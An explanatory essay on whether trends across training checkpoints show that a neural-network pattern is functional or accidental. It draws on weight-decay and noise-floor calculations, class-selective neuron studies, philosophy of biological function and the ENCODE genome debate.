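# Using trends over training to decide whether an internal pattern is functional or accidental

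## What is the argument?

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, often find a regular pattern in a network's inner workings and then have to decide whether the network uses it. The pattern may help produce the network's outputs, or it may be a leftover or by-product of how the network learned. One common way to decide is the trend argument. Researchers look back at copies of the network from different points in training, and infer that the pattern is accidental if training shrank it and functional if training kept it.

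Image classifiers supply a well-studied case. Many of their units, or "neurons", respond more strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, than to the rest. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied these units in ResNet-50, a standard classifier, which they trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They gave each unit a selectivity index (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

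SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. The index ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. For example, a unit with an average response of 3 to cats and 1 to everything else would have an index of 0.5.

The trained network has class-selective units, which respond mainly to one class such as cats, in its early and middle layers. When Ranadive and colleagues switched off units in those layers, starting with the most selective, accuracy fell less than when they switched off units at random. This is evidence against the natural assumption that the network relies on its cat units to recognise cats. They then found that average selectivity had risen sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the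 training pictures), fallen quickly over the next few, and settled at a lower level for the rest of the 90 epochs without disappearing.

Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the early burst of selectivity helped the network to learn, and that the remaining selectivity is vestigial, meaning that it once served training and no longer does. Taken at face value, the trend argument implies nearly the opposite, that the lost selectivity was accidental and the remaining selectivity is functional.

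### The basic concepts

A network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Trott (2026) explains in *How a model got its weights* that a language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next, averaged over many contexts. The loss is therefore low when the model confidently predicts the right word and rises sharply when it is confident in a wrong one.

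The basic method of training is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out the gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. An optimizer is the full recipe for turning gradients into steps; many optimizers average recent gradients or scale the step separately for each weight. Most recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the weight is useful. In the plainest version, one step looks like this:

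w ← w − ηg − ηλw

In each update to a weight w, the term ηg moves the weight towards lower loss and the term ηλw pulls it towards zero, where g is the gradient, η the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. If the gradient stays at zero, the weight shrinks towards zero at a rate that depends on ηλ.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A researcher can measure the same pattern at each checkpoint and plot its size against training time. Pythia, a family of 16 language models built for studies of this kind, has 154 intermediate checkpoints per model, according to *LensLapse* (2026), which presents a tool for browsing them.

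These patterns are often features or circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination of many units' activity. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require a feature's activation to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. That stricter definition rules out unused features. The trend argument needs the looser one because a network can represent information that it does not use, which is the starting point of *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026).

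Ablation means removing a part of a network, or replacing its activity with an average, to see what changes. It is the most direct test of whether a network uses something, but it has known limitations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a successful ablation as a sign that the part is necessary on the inputs tested, and warns that ablation can push a network into states that do not occur in ordinary use. A failed ablation is also ambiguous. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that several units may do the same job, so removing one may change little even if the job matters. They add that ablation only shows what happens to a network that trained with the part in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn it. Tracking a pattern over training seems to avoid some of these problems, and plotting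 the trend takes little work once the checkpoints exist.

### The premises

In full, the trend argument runs as follows.

1. Some force in training removes structure that does not help to lower the loss, and spares structure that does.
2. The force had time to act between the checkpoints under comparison.
3. The measurement tracks the structure, so that it falls when the structure weakens and holds steady when the structure does.
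4. The structure's role stayed the same over that period, and its work did not move to another part of the network.
5. Lowering the training loss is the right standard for calling a structure functional.

Therefore a pattern that training shrinks is accidental, and a pattern that training keeps is functional.

The conclusion joins two inferences that can fail separately. The persistence inference, from "training kept the pattern" to "the pattern is functional", depends on the first clause of premise 1, that training removes whatever is useless. The shrinkage inference, from "training shrank the pattern" to "the pattern is accidental", depends on the second clause, that training spares whatever is useful. Only the first clause would hold if training wore down every pattern alike, and only the second would hold if training were too weak to remove anything.

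Weight decay is the usual candidate for the force. In 1991 Nowlan and Hinton described how the error gradient maintains the weights that matter, while weights that are not critical to performance have small gradients and decay away. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved a version of this for a linear network, one whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. They showed that decay selects the smallest weights that solve the problem, and so suppresses any component irrelevant to it. They then extended the analysis to networks with hidden layers. Studies of grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples, use the same reasoning. But this reasoning is about weights, and a pattern in a network's activations may depend on weights that the network needs for something else. In that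 case, decay cannot remove the pattern without harming the other function.

Premise 2 matters most for the persistence inference, because over a short stretch of training, a useless pattern that is fading slowly looks much like one that training maintains. Premise 3 matters for both inferences, since a plotted number can change for reasons unrelated to the structure. On premise 4, Barez and colleagues report that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. A researcher who tracks one of the original components will see it shrink and may wrongly conclude that the network has dropped the computation.

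Premise 5 is a choice about what counts as "functional". The loss is an average over the training data, so a structure that contributes almost nothing to that average may still determine what the network does with a rare input, or with inputs unlike any in training. "Functional" also has other senses in biology and philosophy, and the argument does not automatically apply to them.

With two possible facts about the pattern and two possible trends, there are four cases, and two of them are errors.

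| | Training shrinks the pattern | Training keeps the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **The pattern is functional** | False dismissal: the shrinkage inference calls a useful pattern accidental | The persistence inference is right |
| **The pattern is accidental** | The shrinkage inference is right | False credit: the persistence inference calls a useless pattern functional |

The class-selective units appear to be an example of both errors within one network. Ranadive and colleagues repeated their ablations at successive epochs and found that removing the most selective units did more damage early in training than later. The effect was clear in two of the three groups of early and middle layers and weaker in the third. They also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in those layers. Networks penalized from the start had lower accuracy throughout training, while those penalized only after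 one to five epochs did about as well as networks with no penalty. So selectivity seems to have been useful shortly before training reduced it, and calling the early burst "accidental" would be a false dismissal. Premise 4 failed because the role changed. Some selectivity remained even though weight decay ran throughout training, but it could be removed with little damage, so calling it "functional" would be false credit.

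Evidence from the last group of layers, next to the output, supports the persistence inference. Selectivity there stayed high until the end of training, and removing the selective units hurt accuracy more than removing random ones.

The evidence for false credit is the stronger of the two. The penalty that did harm in the first epoch was at least four times the level beyond which Leavitt and Morcos had seen serious damage in their own networks. A penalty that raised selectivity in the early epochs did not help either, so the harm could have come from adding a large extra term to the loss when the network had barely begun to learn. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered over 20 epochs or more. Leavitt and Morcos, who applied milder penalties to smaller networks, found that reducing selectivity could raise accuracy by over 2% in one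 network. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy.

### Where the idea comes from

Much of the case for interpreting a network's structures through their history comes from Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, she criticises the habit of explaining a finished model without considering how it developed. She compares this habit, which the title names, to biology before Darwin, when observers could see a bird feeding a cuckoo chick and take it for hospitality. Saphra argues that researchers who examine only the final checkpoint likewise risk mistaking a pleasing story for an explanation.

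The essay borrows from evolution four ways a structure may relate to its past. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may depend on an earlier structure, as the complex eye could develop only after light sensing. It may compete with another structure, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and loses sharpness of vision. Or it may be a side effect that never had a use, which Saphra compares to junk DNA.

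These categories mostly give reasons to expect mistakes when using the table. Vestigial structures and side effects can remain in a finished network without doing anything, so their survival doesn't prove that they have a function. Competition can shrink a useful structure because a rival took over its work or crowded it out. A structure that a later one depends on can be essential until the later one is in place and dispensable afterwards. Saphra recommends only that researchers repeat their analysis of the final model on several earlier checkpoints and ask whether the original interpretation still makes sense. She doesn't claim that survival proves function.

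Her own work shows what that can achieve. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), she, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to classify text many times, changing only the random order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer. The models scored similarly on ordinary test data but fell into clusters. Moving in a straight line between the weights of two models in the same cluster didn't raise the loss much, but moving between clusters meant crossing a barrier of higher loss. The clusters also behaved differently on specially built test sentences. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster relied on which words the two sentences shared and largely ignored syntax.

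Checkpoints gave evidence against one general explanation of the clusters, that models in the one that generalised worse were just at an earlier stage and would have crossed over with more training. Models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some near the boundary did drift towards the better cluster. The history was useful here because the two explanations, an earlier stage and a separate strategy, predicted different histories. If anything, it showed that a worse strategy can persist because training cannot get out of it, so persistence does not show that a strategy is the better one.

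Saphra also states the limit of the method: "Causal claims require interventions!" She compares this to research on antibiotic resistance, where biologists deliberately expose bacteria to the drug rather than wait for a natural experiment. She accepts that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present.

In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra again described class-selective neurons as possibly vestigial and said that preventing them from developing improves performance. That matches Leavitt and Morcos's result with mild penalties better than Ranadive and colleagues' result with strong suppression from the first epoch. Saphra also said that ablating a finished model does not satisfy her, because a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that shutting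 it off breaks something without revealing what the neuron was for.

In the interview, Saphra also discussed when a pattern first appears, whereas the trend argument is about what happens to it afterwards. She said that if a structure is responsible for an ability, one might expect the two to arise together. Her example comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which followed BERT models through training. Attention heads, the parts of the network that weigh the other words in a sentence, abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, and soon afterwards the models improved sharply on a test of difficult grammar.

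In addition to observing the sequence, Chen and colleagues trained further models with a penalty against this attention pattern, and those models never acquired the grammatical ability. Suppressing the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps instead made the model better for a time, which they took as a sign that the pattern competes with other useful strategies. Across runs from different random starting points, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with how capable the models were. A researcher with only the final models might have taken that as evidence that the pattern did nothing.

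Trott reports a similar experience with attention heads that pick out the clue to an ambiguous word, such as "marinated" before "lamb". In a small Pythia model, their attention to the clue rose in step with the model's ability to tell the meanings apart. Trott did not count this as proof that the heads were involved, so he tested them by ablation at every checkpoint. Removing them reduced that ability, though less in larger models, where several heads overlapped. Saphra has more recently taken a similar position. She co-wrote *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a call for more research on training, which describes class-selective neurons as a vestigial remnant of early training. It places confidence in a link between mechanism and behaviour only when the link holds throughout training and across different settings.

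## What does it mean to call a pattern functional?

Calling a pattern in a network functional can mean three things. In the causal sense, the pattern changes the network's output. In the loss sense, the pattern lowers the loss. In the historical sense, the pattern is there because it lowered the loss during training. Ablating the pattern in the finished network gives evidence about the causal and loss senses, but the final weights alone cannot settle the historical sense, because it is a claim about the past.

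A very small model is enough to separate the three. Suppose a courier firm's model predicts how many minutes late a delivery will be by adding one weight if it is raining, another if it is rush hour and a third if the parcel has a red label. Half the deliveries in the training data were made in rain and were all 10 minutes late. The other half were made in rush hour and were all 5 minutes late. None had a red label. The loss is the average squared error, there is no weight decay, and the weights start at random values of 0 for rain, 5 for rush hour and 2 for the label.

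Training raises the rain weight to 10 and never moves the other two, because the rush-hour weight was already right by luck and no training example involved the label. Setting the rain weight to zero would now raise the loss from 0 to 50, and setting the rush-hour weight to zero would raise it to 12.5. Setting the label weight to zero would leave the loss at 0, although that weight makes the model add two minutes to any red-labelled parcel it sees later. If the firm took the finished model to a city where it never rains, the rain weight would stop affecting the predictions, but training would still have raised it to 10 because doing so lowered the loss.

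| Weight | Changes the output | Lowers the loss | Is there because it lowered the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rush hour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red label | Only for red-labelled parcels | No | No |
| Rain, after the move to the dry city | No | No | Yes |

Whether a pattern is functional in the loss sense also depends on which data the loss is measured on. Memorising wrongly labelled examples lowers a network's training loss but not its loss on new examples.

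### Role and history

Philosophers of biology have disagreed since the 1970s over whether a part's function depends on what it does now or on how it came to be there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, took the first view, arguing that scientists assign functions when they explain a system's complicated capacity by breaking the task into simpler tasks for its parts. On his definition, a part x has the function of doing F in a system, relative to a particular explanation of one of the system's capacities, if x can do F and the explanation is adequate and relies partly on x's ability to do F. The heart has the function of pumping relative to the usual explanation of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body. It also makes a noise, but making noise is not its function relative to that explanation, because the explanation doesn't rely on it.

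This is stricter than the causal sense, because an effect on the output counts as a function only if it helps to explain some capacity. Much research on circuits resembles Cummins's analysis, since it explains an ability of the whole network through simpler operations in its parts. His account also allows redundant parts to have functions. Cummins pointed out that a person with two healthy kidneys can do without the left one, yet the left kidney still has the function of cleaning the blood. Likewise, a pattern may have a function in his sense even if ablating it changes nothing.

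The account puts few limits on which capacity to explain. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, noted that housing liver flukes is a function of the liver relative to the body's capacity to die of a fluke infestation. By the same reasoning, a unit that causes a classifier to label foxes as cats has a function relative to the capacity to make that error, even though the unit raises the loss.

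The rival view defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan developed a historical account of what she called proper functions, summarised in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Very roughly, an item has the proper function of doing F if it descends by copying from earlier items that did F, and exists because they did F. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defended a similar definition for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect that natural selection selected it for.

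Because these philosophers define function by history, they can say that a part has failed to perform its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, whereas Cummins required a part to be capable of what it is supposed to do. The historical view has an odd consequence for duplicates, which Millikan accepted. She imagined an exact copy of a person that forms by chance from scattered molecules. Its heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its proper function, because the heart has no history of the right kind. Likewise, if a network's weights came together by chance, no part of it would have a function in the historical sense, even though every ablation would give the same result as in a trained network with identical weights. The rush-hour weight is a real but milder example.

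Cummins objected to using natural selection in this way. He wrote that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". Mutations arise without regard to what a structure does, and selection only affects how many organisms carry each genetic plan. His example was the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Marine species have the opposite problem, yet some have the vacuole anyway, so he doubted that pumping out water explained its presence in either group.

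This objection seems much weaker for neural networks. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the loss, so the effect does alter the plan. But that doesn't by itself show that training built a pattern spread over thousands of weights because of what the whole pattern does.

### Recent selection

In Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory of 1994, a trait's function depends only on recent selection, so the appendix doesn't keep a function just because it had one in distant ancestors. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's definition, which requires that earlier members of the trait's family "were successful under selection in the recent past" and that this is one reason the trait exists today. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, but on this theory they can have flight as their function if selection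 has recently favoured them for flight.

Griffiths defined "recent" more precisely, as a period long enough that a useless trait would have shrunk noticeably, given the mutation rate and population size. A trait is a vestige relative to F if doing F has contributed nothing to fitness for that long.

The persistence inference depends on this modern history sense of function, because it takes survival as a sign that the loss has lately been holding the pattern in place. Griffiths's period does the same work as the premise that the removing force had time to act. Adding weight decay to the courier model shows how the inference is supposed to work. The loss pulls the rush-hour weight towards 5 and decay pulls it towards 0, and the two balance at

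w = 5 / (1 + λ)

With a decay coefficient λ of 0.01, the rush-hour weight settles at about 4.95. The label weight doesn't lower the loss, so it decays towards zero. The rush-hour weight had the right initial value by luck, but it now persists because it lowers the loss, so it has acquired a function in the modern history sense. The persistence inference is correct for both weights. Without decay, both would have persisted, and the inference would have wrongly implied that the label weight has a function.

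Even so, adopting the modern history theory does not make the inference valid, because the theory defines function without implying that every surviving trait has one. Godfrey-Smith allowed that traits might persist "largely through various kinds of inertia", in which case many claims about function would be false.

Schwartz thought this concession was seriously damaging. A useful trait can persist because the population contains no variation for selection to act on, or because selection favours some other effect of the trait. Suppose a mutation makes feathers worse both for flying and for keeping a chick warm. The chicks that carry it may die of cold before they ever fly, so feathers that are good for flying will survive for a reason unrelated to flight. In one of his real cases, researchers removed the Syk gene from mice to study its role in the immune system, but most of the mice died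 before or just after birth, apparently because the gene is also needed for blood vessels to develop. Selection may therefore preserve the gene because of its effect on blood vessels, much as a pattern survives weight decay when the network needs its weights for something else.

Schwartz's own proposal requires that selection favoured the trait for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the trait has recently contributed to survival and reproduction by doing F. For a network, this would mean showing that the loss gradient built the pattern and, separately, that the pattern still helps, neither of which is established by the pattern's survival between checkpoints.

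A similar question to the shrinkage inference has come up in biology. Neander's definition of function required that a trait's effect had made the underlying genes more common. Griffiths objected that a trait can gain a function while it becomes rarer. In a standard model of animal conflict, "doves" retreat from serious fights. When aggressive "hawks" arrive, the share of doves falls until the two types do equally well, then holds steady. During this decline, retreating acquires the function of avoiding injury. A pattern that shrinks to a lower level and stays there could have a similar history, so the fall alone is weak evidence that it was accidental.

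### The human genome

The closest precedent for the trend argument is a dispute over how much of human DNA is functional. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large collaboration to map the working parts of the genome, reported on 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types. It found that 80.4% of the genome takes part in at least one biochemical event, such as being copied into RNA or bound by a protein, in at least one cell type. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) notes that the project counted a region as functional if it showed any of the activities it had mapped, which is close to the loosest version of the causal sense.

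Evolutionary estimates are far lower. They rely on purifying selection, the removal of harmful mutations, which makes important stretches of DNA change more slowly than the rest. *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues, 2013) puts the share of the genome under purifying selection at less than 10%. *Mutational Load* gives a range of 3–15%. The higher figures tend to come from methods that also detect sequences that evolve quickly but are still under constraint.

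Graur and colleagues used the gap to argue against ENCODE. If 80% of the genome is functional and selection protects only 10%, then at least 70% has functions that last indefinitely without selection. That could be true only if no mutation there were ever harmful, which they considered absurd. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) compares the underlying mistake to saying that a pedestrian hit by a car has the function of denting the hood.

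The evolutionary biologist Ford Doolittle objected to the outlook behind the 80% figure. In *The Philosophical Approach* (2015), an interview with Gitschier, he said that many molecular biologists seem to believe every letter of the genome is there for a reason, as if "natural selection doesn't make junk". He thought that how noisy, rather than finely tuned, organisms are was a deep question, and that much of genomics answered it wrongly.

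ENCODE later narrowed the wording of its definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) defines functional elements as stretches of DNA that specify either molecular products or biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". Requiring an activity to play a part in a mechanism brings the definition closer to Cummins's, though it still doesn't mention selection.

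Others defended the original finding by criticizing the use of evolutionary conservation to test for function. In *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, Mattick and Dinger (2013) argued that conservation is only a relative measure. Researchers judge whether a sequence has changed slowly by comparing it with sequences they assume are useless, often the remains of transposons, which are pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. If some of those remains have functions, the comparison is circular. Mattick and Dinger added that sequences that regulate genes can change more freely than those that code for proteins, so a lack of conservation does not prove a lack of function.

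Graur and colleagues have the stronger argument about the 80% figure, at least if "functional" is supposed to explain why the DNA is there, because biochemical activity is too common to be good evidence of that kind of function. Mattick and Dinger's reply still matters for the low estimates, because a poor baseline could make useful DNA look useless. The 80% figure and the low estimates measure different things, so both could be roughly right.

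### By-products and later uses

Some structures persist without selection ever having favoured them, because they come attached to something else. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against inventing a purpose for every trait, since some traits are by-products of how a body fits together. They used "spandrel" to mean the tapering space that is unavoidably left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had planned the spaces for them.

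The courier model also has a spandrel. Once training has finished, the rain weight is exactly twice the rush-hour weight, but no part of the model uses this ratio. Weight decay doesn't change the ratio, since the two weights settle at 10/(1 + λ) and 5/(1 + λ). Someone who plotted it across later checkpoints would see a regular, stable pattern and, using the persistence inference, would call it functional.

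By-products can also become useful later. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for traits that now serve a use for which selection did not originally shape them. Feathers are an example, if they did start out as insulation. Millikan, in a later paper, classed exaptations and biologically useful spandrels as kinds of Cummins function, which seems right for a use that has only just begun. But Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, point out that the use of feathers in flight also helps to explain why there are so many feathers today. Once selection starts to maintain a trait for its new use, that use can become a function in the historical sense too. Something similar could happen in a deep network if a later layer began to rely on a by-product of an earlier one. Ablating the by-product would have no effect before that point but would have one afterwards,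 with little change in the size of the pattern.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Schwartz lists three conditions for natural selection: a trait must vary, the variation must be heritable, and it must make a difference to fitness. A single training run has only one set of weights at a time, with no rival networks, so it can't give a pattern a selected-effect function in the strict sense. But Buller distinguishes two historical theories of function. The stronger requires that selection favoured the trait over alternatives, while the weaker requires only that the trait helped its bearers' ancestors to survive and reproduce, and so contributed to its own reproduction. Training fits the weaker theory better, with lower loss in place of reproductive success.

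Griffiths extends the idea to human tools by treating design as selection among alternatives that the designer only imagines. The gradient is loosely similar, but it compares the current weights only with slightly different ones. A network without the whole pattern may be better but out of reach, as in the language models of Juneja and colleagues, where a barrier of higher loss separated a worse strategy from a better one.

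The missing baseline is a more practical problem. Biologists do have a baseline for DNA. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes how they compare a stretch of DNA with sites they expect to change freely, such as ancient repeats left by transposons and positions within genes where any of the four DNA letters gives the same protein. Much of the genome is indistinguishable from these sites, which supports assuming that a stretch of DNA is junk until someone shows that it has a function. Mattick and Dinger dispute the choice of baseline.

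In some respects a training run is easier to study than an evolutionary lineage. Researchers can repeat it, they know the weight decay coefficient exactly, and they can estimate how much each weight's movement lowered the loss. But they usually lack a neutral rate for patterns, meaning the rate at which a pattern changes when it has no function. They could measure one by planting structures they know to be useless. If a pattern keeps 90% of its size between two checkpoints, that could be strong evidence of function or none at all, depending on how much a useless pattern of the same kind would have kept.

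## Why would training remove something useless, and how fast?

The neutral rate is easy to calculate for a single weight. If the loss stays the same whatever value the weight takes, its gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves it, as with the red-label weight in the courier model.

The same is true of combinations of weights. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) showed that if a smooth change to the weights doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to that change and so cannot push the weights that way. The simplest example is the last layer of a classifier, which gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't alter the probabilities, so the gradient never changes the sum of the weights that connect one unit to all the scores, whichever examples are used to compute it.

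The loss gradient does not remove structure merely because it is useless. Premise 1 of the trend argument therefore depends on another force, usually assumed to be weight decay. Training updates made for other reasons can also overwrite a useless structure, but how fast this happens is much harder to predict.

### The decay timescale

With no gradient, each training step multiplies a weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. After T steps, the weight is

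w_T = w_0 × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

If the learning rate is constant, this is very close to w_0 × exp(−ηλT). The decay timescale is 1/(ηλ), the number of steps the weight takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value.

*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as a typical decay coefficient for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of the weight and the timescale is about 33,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, or three timescales, about 5% of the weight remains. Reaching 1% takes about 154,000 steps.

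However, training runs usually vary the learning rate but not the decay coefficient, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) note in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*. Since the shrinkage per step is the product of the two, lowering the learning rate also slows the decay. Bergsma and colleagues show that the share of the initial weights left at the end depends, to a good approximation, on the average learning rate. They recommend lowering the rate linearly to zero, which makes the average half the peak (ignoring the short warm-up at the start). An unused weight would then keep exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its value after 100,000 steps.

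With this schedule, nearly all the decay happens early.

| Part of a 100,000-step run | Share an unused weight keeps, constant rate | Share it keeps, rate falling linearly to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 steps | 74% | 75% |
| Last 50,000 steps | 22% | 69% |
| Last 10,000 steps | 74% | 98.5% |
| Whole run | 5% | 22% |

Suppose a pattern keeps 90% of its size between two checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, and the learning rate falls linearly over training. That is more than a useless weight would keep at the start of training (75%), but less than it would keep at the end, so the same measurement favours opposite conclusions depending on when it is taken. A researcher who compares only the last few checkpoints will find that almost everything persists, because even useless weights shrink slowly by then.

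These figures apply to AdamW, the main optimizer for language models, as well as to plain gradient descent, because AdamW also subtracts ηλw from each weight directly. Wang and Aitchison describe the weights that AdamW produces as a moving average of recent updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. This is probably the best support for the persistence inference. If a weight is still large after many multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps, almost none of its value can be left over from the start, so later updates must have rebuilt it. But those updates may have served another function or been noise.

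A useless pattern may not shrink at the same rate as its weights. If its strength is the product of two unused weights in successive layers, it shrinks twice as fast as either weight, to about 0.25% of its original strength after three timescales. Some patterns don't shrink at all when their weights do. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) explain in *Rotational Equilibrium* that the length of a weight vector feeding into such a layer can have no effect on the output, because the layer cancels it and only the vector's direction matters. Weight decay shortens the vector without turning it, so a useless pattern after the normalization layer could remain at full strength long after its weights had decayed.

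### The noise floor

The calculation so far assumes that the gradient is zero at every step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a weight can affect individual examples without being useful overall. It might raise the loss on some batches and lower it on others, so that its gradient averages zero but is rarely zero at any one step. Let ξ be this random gradient, with mean zero and variance σ². One step of plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches) then gives

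w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηξ

If the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it, the variance V of the weight changes as

V ← (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ²

Decay shrinks the variance and noise adds to it. The two balance when V is the same before and after the step:

V = ησ² / (2λ − ηλ²) ≈ ησ² / (2λ)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and noise of typical size σ = 0.01, the variance settles at 0.05, so the typical size of the weight is about 0.22. More training will not reduce this. The sign is random, so the average over many runs would be close to zero, but someone who plotted the weight's size in one run would see the curve flatten well above zero and might conclude that the loss was keeping it there.

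A useful weight with equally noisy gradients has a lower floor. If the loss pulls the weight back towards its best value with strength h, the variance around that value is about ησ²/(2(h + λ)). With h = 0.01 and the same decay coefficient, this variance is about a hundredth of the useless weight's.

Kosson and colleagues derived the corresponding balance for whole weight vectors under several optimizers. They modeled training as a random walk in which noise is much larger than the true gradient. This is a drastic simplification, but they report that its predictions held well in a variety of real networks.

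AdamW behaves differently because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Doubling the noise doubles both numbers, and the step stays the same. The noise variance therefore drops out of the formula, and the typical size of a useless weight becomes

√(η / (2λ))

For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, this noise floor is about 0.039, however small the gradient, unless it is exactly zero. A zero gradient produces no step, so a completely unused weight decays towards zero. If a weight started at 0.5, only 0.025 of that would remain after 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, which is less than the noise. From then on, its measured size would mostly reflect noise. AdamW's predecessor adds the decay term to the gradient before the division, and Kosson and colleagues show that the floor then depends on the size of the gradients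 again.

### What happens when the learning rate falls

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the typical size of a useless weight at the floor, under either plain stochastic gradient descent or AdamW. But the weight takes longer to get there, because the decay timescale is four times as long.

If the learning rate falls at the end of a run, a useless weight may never reach its final floor. Suppose the weight has settled at the AdamW floor of 0.039, and the rate then falls linearly to zero over 100,000 steps. The floor falls to zero, but so does the decay that would clear out the old noise, and the weight's typical size only drops to about 0.027, or 71% of where it started. In directions that matter to the loss, the gradient can clear the noise much faster. Bergsma and colleagues argue that reducing this noise is the main benefit of lowering the rate late in training.

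When the learning rate drops, weight decay slows for every weight, and noise starts to shrink at different speeds in different directions. A bend in a pattern's curve at that point is therefore poor evidence about the pattern's function.

Calculating a neutral rate also requires knowing how the optimizer applies weight decay. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that, once AdamW has reached its balance, the ratio of gradient size to weight size is √(2λ/η), where λ is the decay coefficient, η is the learning rate, and both sizes are measured on a scale adjusted for Adam's division. That ratio rises as the learning rate falls, regardless of what the weights do. AdamC, a newer optimizer, avoids this by lowering the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model with 501 billion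 parameters, explains that decay per step then follows the square of the learning-rate schedule, so the balanced size of the weights no longer falls with the learning rate. With the same peak values as before and a linear fall to zero, an unused weight would keep about 37% of its value after 100,000 steps under AdamC, compared with 22% under AdamW.

### Useless structure that gradient descent conserves

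Useless structure can be a relation between weights that are each needed. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u and v, and it is trained to output 1. Both u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = 0.5 achieve this, so the imbalance between the weights in the second pair has no effect on the output.

Gradient flow is an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, the two weights change as

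du/dt = −vL′ and dv/dt = −uL′

The difference of their squares then changes as

d(u² − v²)/dt = 2u(−vL′) − 2v(−uL′) = 0

So gradient flow conserves u² − v². A model that starts with an imbalance of 3.75, as the first pair has, will keep it however long training lasts and whatever the loss is. Adding weight decay contributes −λu to the first equation and −λv to the second, which gives

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²)

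The imbalance now shrinks as exp(−2λt), with a timescale half that of a single unused weight. If the weights start at u = 2 and v = 0.5, decay brings both close to 1. The output still depends on u as much as before, because v has about doubled to compensate. A researcher who tracked only u would see it fall by about half and might call the lost half accidental. That would be correct about the imbalance but would miss the change in v.

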